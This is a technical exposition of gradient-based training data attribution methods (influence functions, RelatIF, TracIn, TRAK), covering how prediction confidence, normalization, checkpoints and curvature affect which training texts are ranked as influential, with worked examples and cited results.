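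A ranking that puts badly predicted examples first is less useful for explaining why the model read a particular digit as a 7. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) looked up the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test digits. For logistic regression with the plain influence function, the searches returned only 2,704 different images, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.168. The same misread digits were thus offered as explanations for thousands of unrelated predictions. In a network that predicts the language of a surname, the top examples for the Russian name Vasyukov were Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, all Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese.

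Their correction starts from a different question. If training may move the parameters only by a small fixed distance, which example should get more weight to change the query's loss the most? Adding weight $\epsilon$ to an example with gradient $g_t$ moves the parameters by $\epsilon\lVert H^{-1}g_t\rVert$, so the permitted $\epsilon$ is inversely proportional to that length, and the score becomes

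$$\frac{g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_t}{\lVert H^{-1}g_t\rVert}$$

RelatIF ranks examples by the cosine between the query's gradient and the parameter change that each example causes. In logistic regression, $1-p_t$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of this cosine, so it cancels. A second version of RelatIF limits the change in the model's predictions rather than in its parameters, and divides each example's influence on the query by the square root of the example's influence on itself. For the query Vasyukov, RelatIF returns Gasyukov, Tsayukov and other names ending in "kov".

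Barshan and colleagues also retrained the digit model without the top image for each of 100 test digits:

| Score | Different top images for 10,000 queries | Mean probability of their labels | Change in the query's loss after removal | Change in all training losses after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 2,704 | 0.168 | 0.0106 | 0.879 |
| RelatIF, limit on parameters | 8,582 | 0.929 | 0.0084 | 0.080 |
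| RelatIF, limit on predictions | 8,776 | 0.938 | 0.0086 | 0.068 |

The last column is the square root of the summed squared changes. The high probabilities in the lower rows are close to guaranteed, since the correction cancels the factor that favored low ones. Retraining showed that the outliers did influence the queries, if anything slightly more than RelatIF's choices did, although the standard errors of 0.002 to 0.003 are too wide to be sure. So the plain influence function was correct about what would happen without the image. But the outliers also influence everything else, whereas RelatIF finds images that matter about as much to the query and about a tenth as much to the rest. Barshan and colleagues think that someone cleaning a dataset may well want to see both lists.

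### Dividing each gradient by its length

RelatIF needs a product with the inverse curvature for every training example, which takes a lot of computation in a large model. Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend a simpler remedy, the plain cosine between gradients. They use the term "low-loss penalty" for the disadvantage of confidently predicted examples.

They also normalize the query's gradient. This can't change the ranking of training examples at a single checkpoint, but it can when scores are summed over checkpoints, as in TracIn. Query and training gradients both tend to be small late in training, so late checkpoints add little to the plain sum. The normalized sum weights checkpoints only by their learning rates.

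Normalizing is still common in work on language models, where the problem can be worse. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) repeats a warning from the paper on LoGra, an attribution method for large models: sequences with very large gradients can dominate influence scores, especially when a sequence's gradient is summed over all its tokens. Akyürek and colleagues found that normalizing improved fact tracing.

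Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the second version of RelatIF for this reason in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They searched 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences for ones that teach a model a rule of grammar without containing the construction the rule governs. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed the 60,000 top-ranked sentences of this kind and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy on the phenomenon always fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, and the median difference was about 12 percentage points. The normalized score clearly finds sentences that matter, but it is hard to say how much the normalization contributes, because they did not test the top sentences from an unnormalized ranking. Their comparison groups were random sentences, sentences with similar vocabulary and direct examples of the construction.

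In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) replaced TracIn's dot product with a cosine, again to limit the effect of gradient size. They asked whether a model that states how sure it is of an answer draws on texts about the question or on texts that are only about confidence. Texts about the question won 0.78 pairwise comparisons for every one they lost in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and 1.42 in the 7-billion-parameter version.

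Using a cosine removes the effect of gradient length, but it doesn't make the score measure content. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* computed cosines between the gradients of question-answering examples while varying the task and the answer format separately. After a correction for noise, the cosine was about 0.4 for different tasks in the same kind of format and about zero for the same questions in different kinds of format.

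### What normalizing a document leaves unchanged

A cosine divides the gradients of all of a document's tokens by the same number, so it leaves their relative weights as they were. Take a text on Marie Curie with two target tokens. One is "Warsaw", with $p = 0.98$. The other is a misspelled word, with $p = 0.1$. To keep the numbers simple, let the two gradients have length 1 before the error size multiplies them, and let them be perpendicular. The document's gradient is the average of (0.02, 0) and (0, 0.9):

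$$(0.01,\;0.45)$$

Its length is about 0.4501, and dividing by that gives

$$(0.022,\;0.9998)$$

The misspelling outweighs "Warsaw" by a factor of 45 both before and after the division. A query about Curie's birthplace, with a gradient along the first axis, has a cosine of 0.022 with this document, compared with 1 if the misspelled word were removed.

The travel article from the earlier example, in which the model did not expect "Warsaw", had a similarity of 0.1 to the same query. If "Warsaw" is the article's only token, its cosine is also 0.1, and it still ranks above the Curie document, which states the fact. Reversing the order would require normalizing each token's gradient before averaging. The Curie document would then have the gradient (0.5, 0.5) and a cosine of 0.71 with the query.

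This also means that difficult text anywhere in a document can lower its cosine. When a paragraph of hard, unrelated text is added, the contribution of "Warsaw" to the dot product stays proportional to its share of the tokens, but the cosine falls further because the added text lengthens the rest of the gradient.

### When a large token error means bad data

If digits with wrong labels rank first, something similar ought to happen with tokens. *Error Norm Truncation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this idea. At each step, the method measures the length of the prediction error at every target token and drops the tokens with the longest errors from the loss.

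Two predictions with the same loss can have errors of different lengths. If the model gives the target a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The error has a length of 0.995 if the remaining 0.99 is spread evenly over 99 other tokens, and 1.40 if it all falls on one other token. In the first case, the context allows many continuations, as in "I live in a", or the model hasn't learned much yet. The second case is more suspicious. Li and colleagues give the example of a text that names Baltimore as the capital of Maryland when the model gives Annapolis a high probability. The error size $1-p$ couldn't separate the two cases, because it ranks tokens in the same order as the loss.

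They trained GPT-2 Large from scratch on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. At first even the longest errors had a length close to 1, since the model spread its probability over many tokens. After about 500 steps the longest errors began to grow, and a threshold above 1 started to remove tokens. Perplexity on held-out text (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) was 25.88 with ordinary training, 24.64 when they dropped the sentences with the highest loss, and 24.30 when they dropped the tokens with the longest errors.

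The results for translation were more mixed. Li and colleagues added untranslated sentences as noise to an English–French training set and scored the resulting translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. With noise half the size of the clean data, their method scored 32.4, against 28.6 for ordinary training and 30.3 for the best alternative. With 10% noise, it scored 33.3, below ordinary training's 34.9. They expect smaller gains on carefully curated data.

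One of their comparisons looks at both ends of the scale. They removed whole sentences from the training data for translation from English into four languages, choosing the ones with the largest errors, the ones with the smallest, or random ones:

| Share of sentences removed | Largest errors | Smallest errors | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.38 | 34.38 | 34.38 |
| 20% | 34.50 | 33.72 | 33.95 |
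| 60% | 33.05 | 31.15 | 30.62 |

The model could most easily do without the sentences that would get the most weight in a gradient score. Well-predicted sentences were worth about as much as random ones, slightly more when a fifth of the data was removed and slightly less when most of it was. A developer who takes a high score as a sign of valuable data may therefore be looking at a list that tends to rank errors high.

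## Fact tracing in MT5: when a fact is already learned

A score computed late in training gives little weight to the texts from which the model learned a fact early on. Akyürek and colleagues called this problem saturation in 2022, when they tested whether they could use gradients to find the sentences that a model's factual answers came from.

### Real facts and made-up facts

They fine-tuned MT5-base, a multilingual model with 580 million parameters, which reads a text with a gap and generates the missing words. The loss covers only those words, so each example's gradient comes from a few target tokens rather than a whole document.

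Their dataset of real facts, FTRACE-TREX, uses Wikipedia abstracts labeled with the facts each sentence states. For each fact in a sentence, one training example hides the subject and another hides the object, which gives about 1.56 million examples. The 31,479 queries are simple sentences about the same facts, such as "Mishal Husain works for ___", where the answer is the BBC. For each query, the answer key lists every training example that states the fact, 83 on average. A sentence appears several times with different gaps, so its score is the highest of any version.

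FTRACE-SYNTH, the synthetic dataset, randomly links 5,000 numbered entities through 37 relations such as "was born in" and "is owned by". Each entity has four names (entity 4, for example, is "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" or "entity-IV"), and each relation has two wordings, so a query often shares few words with the sentences that answer it. The 50,000 facts yield 3.19 million training examples, of which 62 are correct for each query.

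MT5's pretraining data included Wikipedia, so the model had already learned many of the real facts. The right answer was among its top three predictions for 24.3% of queries before fine-tuning and 47.42% after. The fine-tuning sentences can't be the source of facts the model had already learned, so the main test uses only facts learned during fine-tuning. For these, the right answer was outside the top three predictions before fine-tuning and was the top prediction afterwards. This criterion is imperfect, because an answer that ranked fourth may have needed only a small change to reach first. On the made-up facts, accuracy rose from 0 to 81%.

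Scoring every training example for every query would have taken too long, so Akyürek and colleagues ranked a smaller candidate set for each query. It contained all the correct examples, BM25's top 100, 100 random examples with the same answer as the query, and 100 other random examples. The set leaves out most wrong examples, so a gradient method's result is an upper bound on its result over the whole dataset. BM25's result is exact because the set includes everything it ranks highly. A gradient method that loses to BM25 in this test would therefore also lose in a full search, but one that wins in this test might still lose in a full search.

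### BM25 wins on the real facts

The table shows mean reciprocal rank, multiplied by 100. TracIn here sums cosines over three checkpoints. The embedding method compares hidden states and uses no gradients. The "same answer" baseline gives an equal score to every example whose answer matches the query's.

| Method | Real facts, fine-tuned model | Real facts, pretrained model | Made-up facts, fine-tuned model |
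|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 14.50 | 14.50 | 36.47 |
| BM25 | 77.55 | 77.55 | 87.69 |
| TracIn | 48.56 | 62.38 | 100.00 |
| Embeddings | 64.29 | 60.59 | 99.58 |

TracIn used checkpoints from steps 5,000, 10,000 and 30,000 of fine-tuning for the fine-tuned model, and from steps 5,100, 10,200 and 15,300 of pretraining for the pretrained model. The pretraining checkpoints came long before the model had learned the facts in question, and using them raised TracIn's result by almost 14 points. The embedding method got slightly worse with the pretrained model, so the improvement seems specific to gradients.

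TracIn's mistakes are often texts that share a name or an answer with the query. For the query about Mishal Husain, it ranked a sentence about the birthplace of Abdul Aziz Bin Dato Haji Husain third. TracIn did best when Akyürek and colleagues used only the gradient of the embedding layer, which stores one vector per vocabulary token. A text changes only the input vectors of tokens it contains, so two texts can match in this layer only through tokens they share. Even the best gradient score therefore depended partly on shared wording, which BM25 measures directly.

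### How learning a fact hides its source

Take the sentence about Marie Curie's birthplace and suppose a model sees it several times during fine-tuning. The query asks for the same fact, so the model's error on the query falls along with its error on the sentence. With invented but plausible numbers:

| Moment in training | $p$ in the sentence | $p$ in the query | Product of the error sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
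| Before the first step on the sentence | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Partway through learning | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| First saved checkpoint | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Last checkpoint | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.00001 |

Nearly all the learning happens before the first checkpoint. At every later checkpoint, both gradients are close to zero, and so is their dot product. TracIn sums these dot products, so it gives the sentence a tiny score even though the sentence taught the model the fact.

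The late score still correctly measures the effect of one more training step. A low score at the end of training means that the model has little left to learn from the sentence. The model may have learned a great deal from it early on, or never learned anything from it.

The tail-patch test of Chang and colleagues trains a finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage. It measures only what the model can still learn from that passage. In their 8-billion-parameter model, a step on a sentence that states the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 percentage points on average, while a step on passages chosen by their gradient method, TrackStar, raised it by 0.90 points. The difference doesn't show which texts contributed more during pretraining.

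The difference matters because a developer choosing data for the next stage of training wants to know what the model can still learn from a text, while someone asking where a false claim came from wants to know what the model has already learned from it.

### Was saturation really the cause?

Akyürek and colleagues give two other reasons why gradient methods might do worse than BM25 on real facts. The queries and the Wikipedia sentences use the same names, which helps BM25 because it matches words. The pretraining corpus also contains many similar sentences, so an answer may depend on so many texts that each has only a weak signal.

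Of these explanations, only saturation predicts that the signal was strong and then faded as the model learned. Shared wording raises BM25's score but doesn't explain why TracIn's is low. Spread influence would weaken a single text's signal even at a checkpoint where the model still got the fact wrong.

The results on made-up facts can't separate the effects of the three obstacles, because all three shrink together. The facts are new to the model, their wording varies, and nothing in the pretraining corpus resembles them. The task is also easier in general. The same-answer baseline scored 36.47 on made-up facts and 14.50 on real ones, and BM25 gained ten points even though it had fewer shared words to match. To isolate saturation, an experiment would have to keep the facts and wording fixed and vary only whether the model had learned the facts when the gradients were taken.

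Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) provide separate evidence for the role of shared wording. In *FASTTRACK*, they had another model paraphrase the FTRACE-TREX queries, and the share of queries for which BM25's top result was correct fell from 83% to 62%.

The case for saturation rests mainly on the gain from pretraining checkpoints, and several other results don't fit it well:

- TracIn did about equally well at each of the three fine-tuning checkpoints, with 49.07, 47.30 and 48.69. If gradients were fading between steps 5,000 and 30,000, one would expect a decline. The facts could all have saturated before step 5,000, but nothing in the results confirms this.
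- For facts that MT5 learned during pretraining, the order reverses. TracIn scored 64.18 with fine-tuning checkpoints and 54.45 with pretraining ones, although these are the facts that should be most saturated by the time of fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues warn against comparing these facts with the ones learned later, because they have 2.5 times as many correct texts. That doesn't explain a reversal between two sets of checkpoints on the same queries.
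- The made-up facts were also learned during fine-tuning, and TracIn found sentences that state them anyway.

There is also a theoretical difficulty, because this version of TracIn uses cosines, which remove the factor $1-p$ when the missing answer is a single token. A learned fact should then be as easy to find as an unlearned one until the numbers become too small to represent accurately.

Saturation can still cause problems when the answer has several tokens, because cosine similarity doesn't change their relative weights. If the model assigns $p = 0.999$ to the token that identifies a person and $p = 0.9$ to the common ending of the name, the ending gets a hundred times the weight, and the cosine mostly compares endings.

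Saturation follows from the mathematics and would worsen the results of a plain dot product. It is one possible explanation for the 48.56, but probably not a complete one.

Chang and colleagues suspect saturation in pretraining as well. TrackStar found fewer passages that state the fact for very common facts (at least 10,000 mentions in the corpus). For a query about the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country, it ranked a passage about a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra first. They suggest that the model learned such facts early and had small gradients for them by the end of training. But some of the most common "facts" in the data were artifacts, such as an unnamed "City" located in the United States, so part of the drop is unrelated to learning.

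### Normalization and the end-of-text token

Normalizing the gradients mattered most on the pretrained model. Without it, TracIn's score fell by 32.90 points. On the fine-tuned model, it fell by 3.36 points, which is within the measurement error. Chang and colleagues also found a large effect at a far greater scale, when they searched the entire pretraining corpus. Their mean reciprocal rank was 0.003 with a gradient dot product and 0.252 with a cosine. The dot product often retrieved long, irrelevant passages because their gradients were large.

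Another MT5 comparison shows how much a single badly predicted token can distort a score. When Akyürek and colleagues included an end-of-text marker after the answer in the target, TracIn's score fell by 24.77 points on the pretrained model but rose by 5.50 on the fine-tuned one. They point out that MT5 was pretrained to fill several gaps in a row, rather than to end the text after one. The marker's prediction error was therefore presumably large, and its gradient, which has nothing to do with the fact, dominated the example's gradient. After fine-tuning, the model predicts the marker well, so the marker's weight drops to almost zero. Yu and colleagues later retrained models on this dataset to measure which texts the models depend on, and they left such format tokens out of the loss.

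The error weight usefully suppresses formatting that the model has already learned, but it also suppresses learned facts by the same mechanism.

### Why raw gradients misjudge the size of a step

TracIn's formula assumes that a training step moves the parameters in proportion to the gradient. MT5's optimizer, Adafactor, doesn't do this. Like AdamW, it keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient, $V_i$, and divides the gradient by its square root. To first order, a step on the text $z$ then lowers the query's loss by

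$$\eta \sum_i \frac{\nabla_i L(q)\,\nabla_i L(z)}{\sqrt{V_i}}$$

Suppose one parameter usually has gradients of about 0.1 and another of about 0.001, and the query's gradient is (0.1, 0.001). Text A has the gradient (0.1, 0) and text B has (0, 0.001). The raw dot product is 0.01 for A and 0.000001 for B, so A scores 10,000 times higher. But Adafactor would move the first parameter as far for A as it moves the second for B, so A's actual effect on the query is only 100 times B's.

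If every gradient becomes ten times smaller late in training, the raw dot product becomes a hundred times smaller. But the optimizer's steps return to their old length once its running averages catch up, apart from changes in the learning rate. A sum of raw dot products over checkpoints therefore understates how far late steps move the model.

Without rescaled gradients, TracIn lost 7.20 points on the pretrained model and 3.83 on the fine-tuned one, although the second figure is within the error. In the 8-billion-parameter model of Chang and colleagues, rescaling raised the mean reciprocal rank of normalized gradients from 0.266 to 0.300. A curvature correction alone raised it to 0.290, and the two together raised it to 0.295. This overlap is expected because rescaling divides both gradients by $\sqrt{V_i}$, which amounts to a curvature correction that treats each parameter separately.

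Rescaling doesn't rescue confident tokens, though. All texts at a given checkpoint share the same $V_i$, so each token's gradient keeps its factor $1-p$.

### Does adding up checkpoints bring the past back?

Summing over checkpoints helps against saturation only if at least one checkpoint is from before the model learned the fact, and a model learns different facts at different times. Akyürek and colleagues therefore spaced their three checkpoints by training loss progress, which places more of them where the model is learning fastest.

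The best single checkpoint scored 49.07 in fine-tuning and 62.98 in pretraining, about half a point more than the sum in each case. But picking that checkpoint requires knowing the results. The worst pretraining checkpoint scored 54.77, so using the sum avoided the risk of a bad choice.

Chen and colleagues also preferred a single checkpoint, and a later one worked better for them. With 100 queries and a fixed pool of 10,000 texts, TracIn's top result was correct for only 19% of queries after 80,000 steps of fine-tuning and only 10% after 30,000. On F1, the harmonic mean of recall and the share of retrieved texts that are correct, TracIn scored 0.02 and BM25 scored 0.40. They found that TracIn missed texts that state the fact but hide a different part of it, which is a problem with the targets rather than the choice of checkpoint.

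Summing over checkpoints did better in a more recent comparison. Yu and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model made-up facts about functions and saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints. The gradient dot product found 7% of the correct documents on average at the final checkpoint, and 21% when summed over all eight. For cosines, the figures were 8% and 28%. But EK-FAC, the approximate influence function, found 59% with the final checkpoint alone. On a harder task with sorting rules, summing improved the dot product only from 4% to 6%.

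Each additional checkpoint takes more time and storage. In the same experiments, a compressed version of TracIn took about 20 minutes per checkpoint to process 500 documents, or 2.7 hours for all eight. At the scale of pretraining, storage is the larger obstacle. Chang and colleagues' compressed gradients take up 87 terabytes for one checkpoint, so storing them for three would take 261 terabytes.

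### Following one step to the end of training

Even a complete set of checkpoints would leave something out, because TracIn ignores what happens after a text's own step. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, ask what the final model would be like if a text had been missing from the step $s$ that used it, with every other step keeping its data. Their estimate for plain gradient descent is

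$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(q;\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\right]\nabla L(z;\theta_s)$$

The training text's gradient comes from step $s$, so it reflects the size of the prediction error when the model trained on that text. The query's gradient comes from the final model. If that model now answers the query confidently, all scores are small, but for a one-token query they shrink by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

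The product in the middle, where $H_k$ is the curvature of the loss on batch $k$, follows the text's effect through the later steps. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an early text about quantum computing matters less to the final model if many similar texts come later, because they would have taught the model the same things, but it keeps its influence if few do. An ordinary influence function would give two identical texts the same score wherever they appeared in training.

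To make the calculation feasible, they approximate the curvature by the products of the later texts' own gradients, which reintroduces the error weight. In the logistic regression on digits, an image predicted with $p = 0.98$ adds curvature in proportion to $p(1-p)$, or 0.0196, but the squared gradient gives $(1-p)^2$, or 0.0004. A later repeat that the model already predicts well would then barely reduce the early text's credit, even though the model could have learned the fact from the repeat if the early text had been missing.

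The method also needs a gradient for every training example at the step that used it. An uncompressed gradient is as large as the model, so Wang and colleagues store compressed gradients and compute the scores backwards from the end of training.

They applied it to a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text corpus. The average influence of a batch on the final model was high for a brief period at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. They also used gradient similarity to choose better batches. Choosing them only in the opening period, less than 4% of the run, gave about half the improvement of choosing them throughout. That experiment measured general performance, not single facts, but it suggests that texts from the start of training can shape the final model long after their own gradients have shrunk.

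## TRAK and the confidence factor it keeps separate

The factor $1-p$ is normally part of the gradient, which makes it hard to study on its own. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) computes it separately. It scores a training example by multiplying a similarity by $1-p$, so one can see what the weight does and change it without changing the similarity.

### Turning a network into a logistic regression

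Influence functions work much better for logistic regression than for deep networks, so Park and colleagues approximate the trained network by a logistic regression and score the training examples for that regression. The approximation requires a single number $f$ that describes the model's output on an example. The training loss has to be a convex function of $f$, and $f$ should be nearly linear in the parameters.

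With two classes, the logit serves this purpose. With 1,000 classes, as in the image collection ImageNet, comparing every pair of classes would take about a million separate regressions. Park and colleagues avoid this because every example comes with its correct answer. They use the log-odds of that answer:

$$f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Since $e^{-f} = (1-p)/p$, the sum $1+e^{-f}$ equals $1/p$, and cross-entropy becomes

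$$-\log p = \log\left(1+e^{-f}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a logistic regression with two classes, the correct answer and everything else. The equation is exact no matter how many classes the original problem has.

Near the trained parameters $\theta^*$, Park and colleagues replace $f$ with the linear approximation $f(\theta^*) + g\cdot(\theta-\theta^*)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the log-odds. This turns the network into a logistic regression in which each training example is represented by its gradient $g$ instead of the vector of pixels used in the digit classifier.

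Replacing the loss itself with a straight line would be simpler but much less accurate. For an example with $p = 0.5$, the log-odds are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the log-odds rise by 4, the true loss falls to 0.02, but the straight line gives −1.31, even though cross-entropy can't be negative. Park and colleagues argue that approximating too little is also a problem, because the next stage of the calculation then has to handle all of the network's nonlinearity in a single step, as the ordinary influence function does. They also cite earlier work in which the log-odds of a prediction were close to a sum of fixed contributions from the training examples, which is what additive attribution scores assume.

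### A similarity multiplied by $1-p$

As before, the gradient of the loss is the error size times the vector $v$, which here is $-g$. To estimate what happens when training example $i$ is absent, Park and colleagues take one Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a parabola with the same slope and curvature as the remaining loss. They then simplify the result to

$$\text{score}_i = g_q^{\top}\,(G^{\top}G)^{-1}\,g_i \times (1-p_i)$$

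Each row of the matrix $G$ is one training example's gradient $g$. The part of the formula before the multiplication sign measures how similar the training example is to the query, giving less weight to directions that many training examples share. The weights $1-p_i$ form a diagonal matrix, $Q$. In practice, TRAK first shortens the gradients with a random projection, and it averages the final scores over several trained models.

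The score leaves out the query's own weight, $1-p_q$, because it estimates a change in the query's log-odds rather than in its loss. This matters for queries with several tokens. Park and colleagues sum the log-odds of an answer's tokens, and with that sum as the output, the two texts in the "Warsaw, Poland" example would score the same instead of differing by a factor of ten.

The TRAK paper tests its scores on models trained on 100 random halves of the training set. For each half, it predicts the log-odds of a query by adding up the scores of the examples in that half. It then computes the rank correlation between the predicted and actual values across the halves. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, TRAK reached 0.271, against 0.056 for TracIn and 0.037 for influence functions on the last layer. For a BERT model that judges whether a sentence answers a question, the figures were 0.416,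 0.077 and 0.114, in the same order.

The TRAK paper also changes parts of the formula, using only two of CIFAR-10's classes. TRAK leaves out two terms of the full Newton step. One is a leverage correction, and the other is a diagonal matrix $R$ with entries $p_i(1-p_i)$, which turns $G^{\top}G$ into $G^{\top}RG$, the curvature of the logistic loss.

| Version | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.499 |
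| Without $Q$ | 0.391 |
| With $R$ | 0.403 |
| With $R$ and the leverage correction | 0.430 |
| Without $(G^{\top}G)^{-1}$ | 0.056 |

The weight clearly helped here, although far less than the matrix inverse did. It may have helped partly because of how Park and colleagues estimate it. They train each model on a random half of the data and average $1-p_i$ over all the models, including those that never saw example $i$. Suppose an image has $p = 0.99$ in the models that trained on it and $p = 0.7$ in the others. Its average weight is then about 0.155 instead of 0.01, so saturation hides much less of its influence. A developer who has pretrained a language model only once, on all the data, can't compute this average.

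### One weight for a whole document

Log-odds describe a single prediction, and a document contains hundreds. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DSDM*, extended TRAK to language models so that they could choose pretraining data. They scored 217 million slices of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, using models with 125 million parameters. For a slice with $T$ predicted tokens, the output and the weight are

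$$\bar f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_j \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}, \qquad Q = 1-\bar p$$

where $\bar p$ is the average target probability. Engstrom and colleagues call $\bar f$ a mean but print it as a sum, which gives the same ranking when all slices are equally long. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, also average over tokens, but they leave out $Q$, because very confident predictions fill it with zeros, and report no loss of accuracy and often a gain.

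The exact link to logistic regression breaks at this point. A document's loss is the average of $\log(1+e^{-f_j})$ over its tokens, and the average log-odds don't determine that value. The gradients differ too. Leaving out the minus sign, cross-entropy gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_j (1-p_j)\,g_j$$

while the document-level version of TRAK uses

$$(1-\bar p)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_j g_j$$

Averaged over a document's tokens, the product of error size and gradient equals the average error size times the average gradient, plus the covariance between error size and gradient. This covariance lets badly predicted tokens dominate the document's gradient, and it disappears when the whole document gets a single weight.

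Take the two-token text on Marie Curie again, with "Warsaw" at $p = 0.98$, a misspelled word at $p = 0.1$, and a query that matches only "Warsaw". The average target probability is 0.54, so the document's weight is 0.46. Without any curvature correction, the results are:

| | Part from "Warsaw" | Part from the misspelling | Score for the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per token | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
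| One weight per document | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The travel article, whose only token is a surprising "Warsaw", scores 0.09 with either per-token weights or a single document weight. It ranks above the text on Curie with per-token weights and below it with a single document weight.

A document-level weight also varies little between documents, because every long text mixes easy and hard tokens. When Chang and colleagues ran TRAK on Wikipedia sentences, the weights were between 0.6 and 1.0, and multiplying by them hardly changed the results. One sentence could get at most about 1.7 times the weight of another, compared with 45 times for the two tokens in the example. This version of TRAK therefore has almost no confidence weight, even though $Q$ contains $1-p$.

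### Does the token-level weight help?

Chang and colleagues compared several output functions for TrackStar and chose the ordinary loss because its gradients worked best. Using the loss instead of the log-odds restores the separate factor $1-p_j$ for each token.

Chang and colleagues' search through 19.6 million sentences suggests that the confidence factor can matter a great deal. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.001, and a training step on the passages it retrieved lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.02 percentage points. The plain dot product of loss gradients, with no normalization or curvature correction, reached 0.064 and raised the probability by 0.35 points. Chang and colleagues attribute TRAK's result largely to its correcting for confidence per example instead of per token, and partly to its lack of normalization. Since the plain dot product isn't normalized either,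 normalization can't explain the gap between these two scores. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight on training tokens, because the query's gradient and the curvature matrix also differ between the two methods.

A possible explanation is noise from the many tokens that a model predicts almost perfectly, such as the second half of a long name. The log-odds gradient compares the target token with the alternatives, however small their total probability. For a token with $p = 0.9999$, the gradient depends on which of several very improbable tokens comes second, which probably has little to do with the content of the text. The factor $1-p_j$ makes this gradient 10,000 times smaller, while the document-level weight does not shrink it relative to the gradients of other tokens.

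Engstrom and colleagues nevertheless got good results with one weight per document. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on data selected for three target tasks. These models did as well on a varied set of other benchmarks as models trained on random data with twice the compute. Some of the texts that TRAK selected for individual tasks looked like nonsense. Engstrom and colleagues' results are compatible with Chang and colleagues' because Engstrom's team averaged each text's score over many target examples, which cancels some of the noise, while Chang's team needed to find a handful of sentences for one fact.

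TRAK can score low on retrieval and still identify examples that influence the model. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a small MT5 model on the FTRACE-TREX sentences, where the output covers only the few hidden tokens. With 300 distractors per query, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.42, well above TracIn's 0.09 but below BM25's 0.77. For 50 facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning, they then removed each method's top 500 examples per fact and fine-tuned again. Accuracy on those facts fell by 34% without TRAK's choices and by 10% without BM25's, although about 18,000 examples were removed in each case. Removing all 10,780 examples that the answer key lists as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 12%. TRAK had evidently found texts that the model depended on but the answer key didn't list.

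### How curvature can undo the weight

The inverse curvature can offset the factor $1-p$, as it did for the small group of similar digits. A model with a single parameter shows how large the effect can be. Let the parameter be the log-odds of the correct answer. The gradient of the loss then has size $1-p$, and the curvature is $p(1-p)$. An influence function divides the first by the second, after adding a small constant $\lambda$, the damping, which keeps the result from blowing up where the curvature is close to zero:

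$$\frac{1-p}{p(1-p)+\lambda}$$

With no damping, this is just $1/p$. A confident prediction pushes the parameter only weakly, but the loss is also so flat there that little holds the parameter in place, and the weak push moves it almost as far as a strong one would. The table compares two such models, one with $p = 0.5$ and one with $p = 0.99$:

| | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.99$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
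| Raw gradient | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 |
| Corrected step, $\lambda = 0$ | 2.00 | 1.01 | 2.0 |
| Corrected step, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 1.92 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Corrected step, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.43 | 0.09 | 16 |
| Corrected step, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.40 | 0.01 | 40 |

Without damping, the correction removes nearly all of the prediction-error weight, but most of that weight returns as the damping $\lambda$ grows. For confident predictions, this shift happens roughly where the error size equals $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a token at $p = 0.99$ has an error of only 0.01, so it keeps most of its disadvantage.

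Language models need not behave like the example in the table, where each prediction has its own parameter. If both predictions depended on the same parameter, they would share its curvature, the average of 0.25 and 0.0099, or about 0.13. Dividing both gradients by 0.13 would leave their ratio at 50. Tokens in a language model share most directions to some degree, and compression makes them share more. Engstrom and colleagues reduced each gradient to 16,384 numbers, which left more than 13,000 slices of text for every dimension, so few facts, if any, can have had their own direction.

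How a method approximates the curvature also matters. TRAK's matrix $G^{\top}G$ contains log-odds gradients and no confidence factor. In the one-parameter model it equals 1 for every $p$, so the ratio stays at 50 and $Q$ keeps its full effect. Adding $R$ brings the confidence factor back into the curvature. In the tests on photographs, this lowered the rank correlation to 0.403, close to the 0.391 that TRAK reached without $Q$. The drop is consistent with $R$ cancelling much of $Q$'s effect, though $R$ also changes the matrix in other ways.

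TrackStar has the opposite tendency. Chang and colleagues estimate curvature from products of loss gradients, which in the one-parameter model gives $(1-p)^2$ instead of $p(1-p)$. Without damping, the corrected step would be $1/(1-p)$, or 2 for the uncertain prediction and 100 for the confident one. Shared directions presumably prevent such a large gap in their 8-billion-parameter model.

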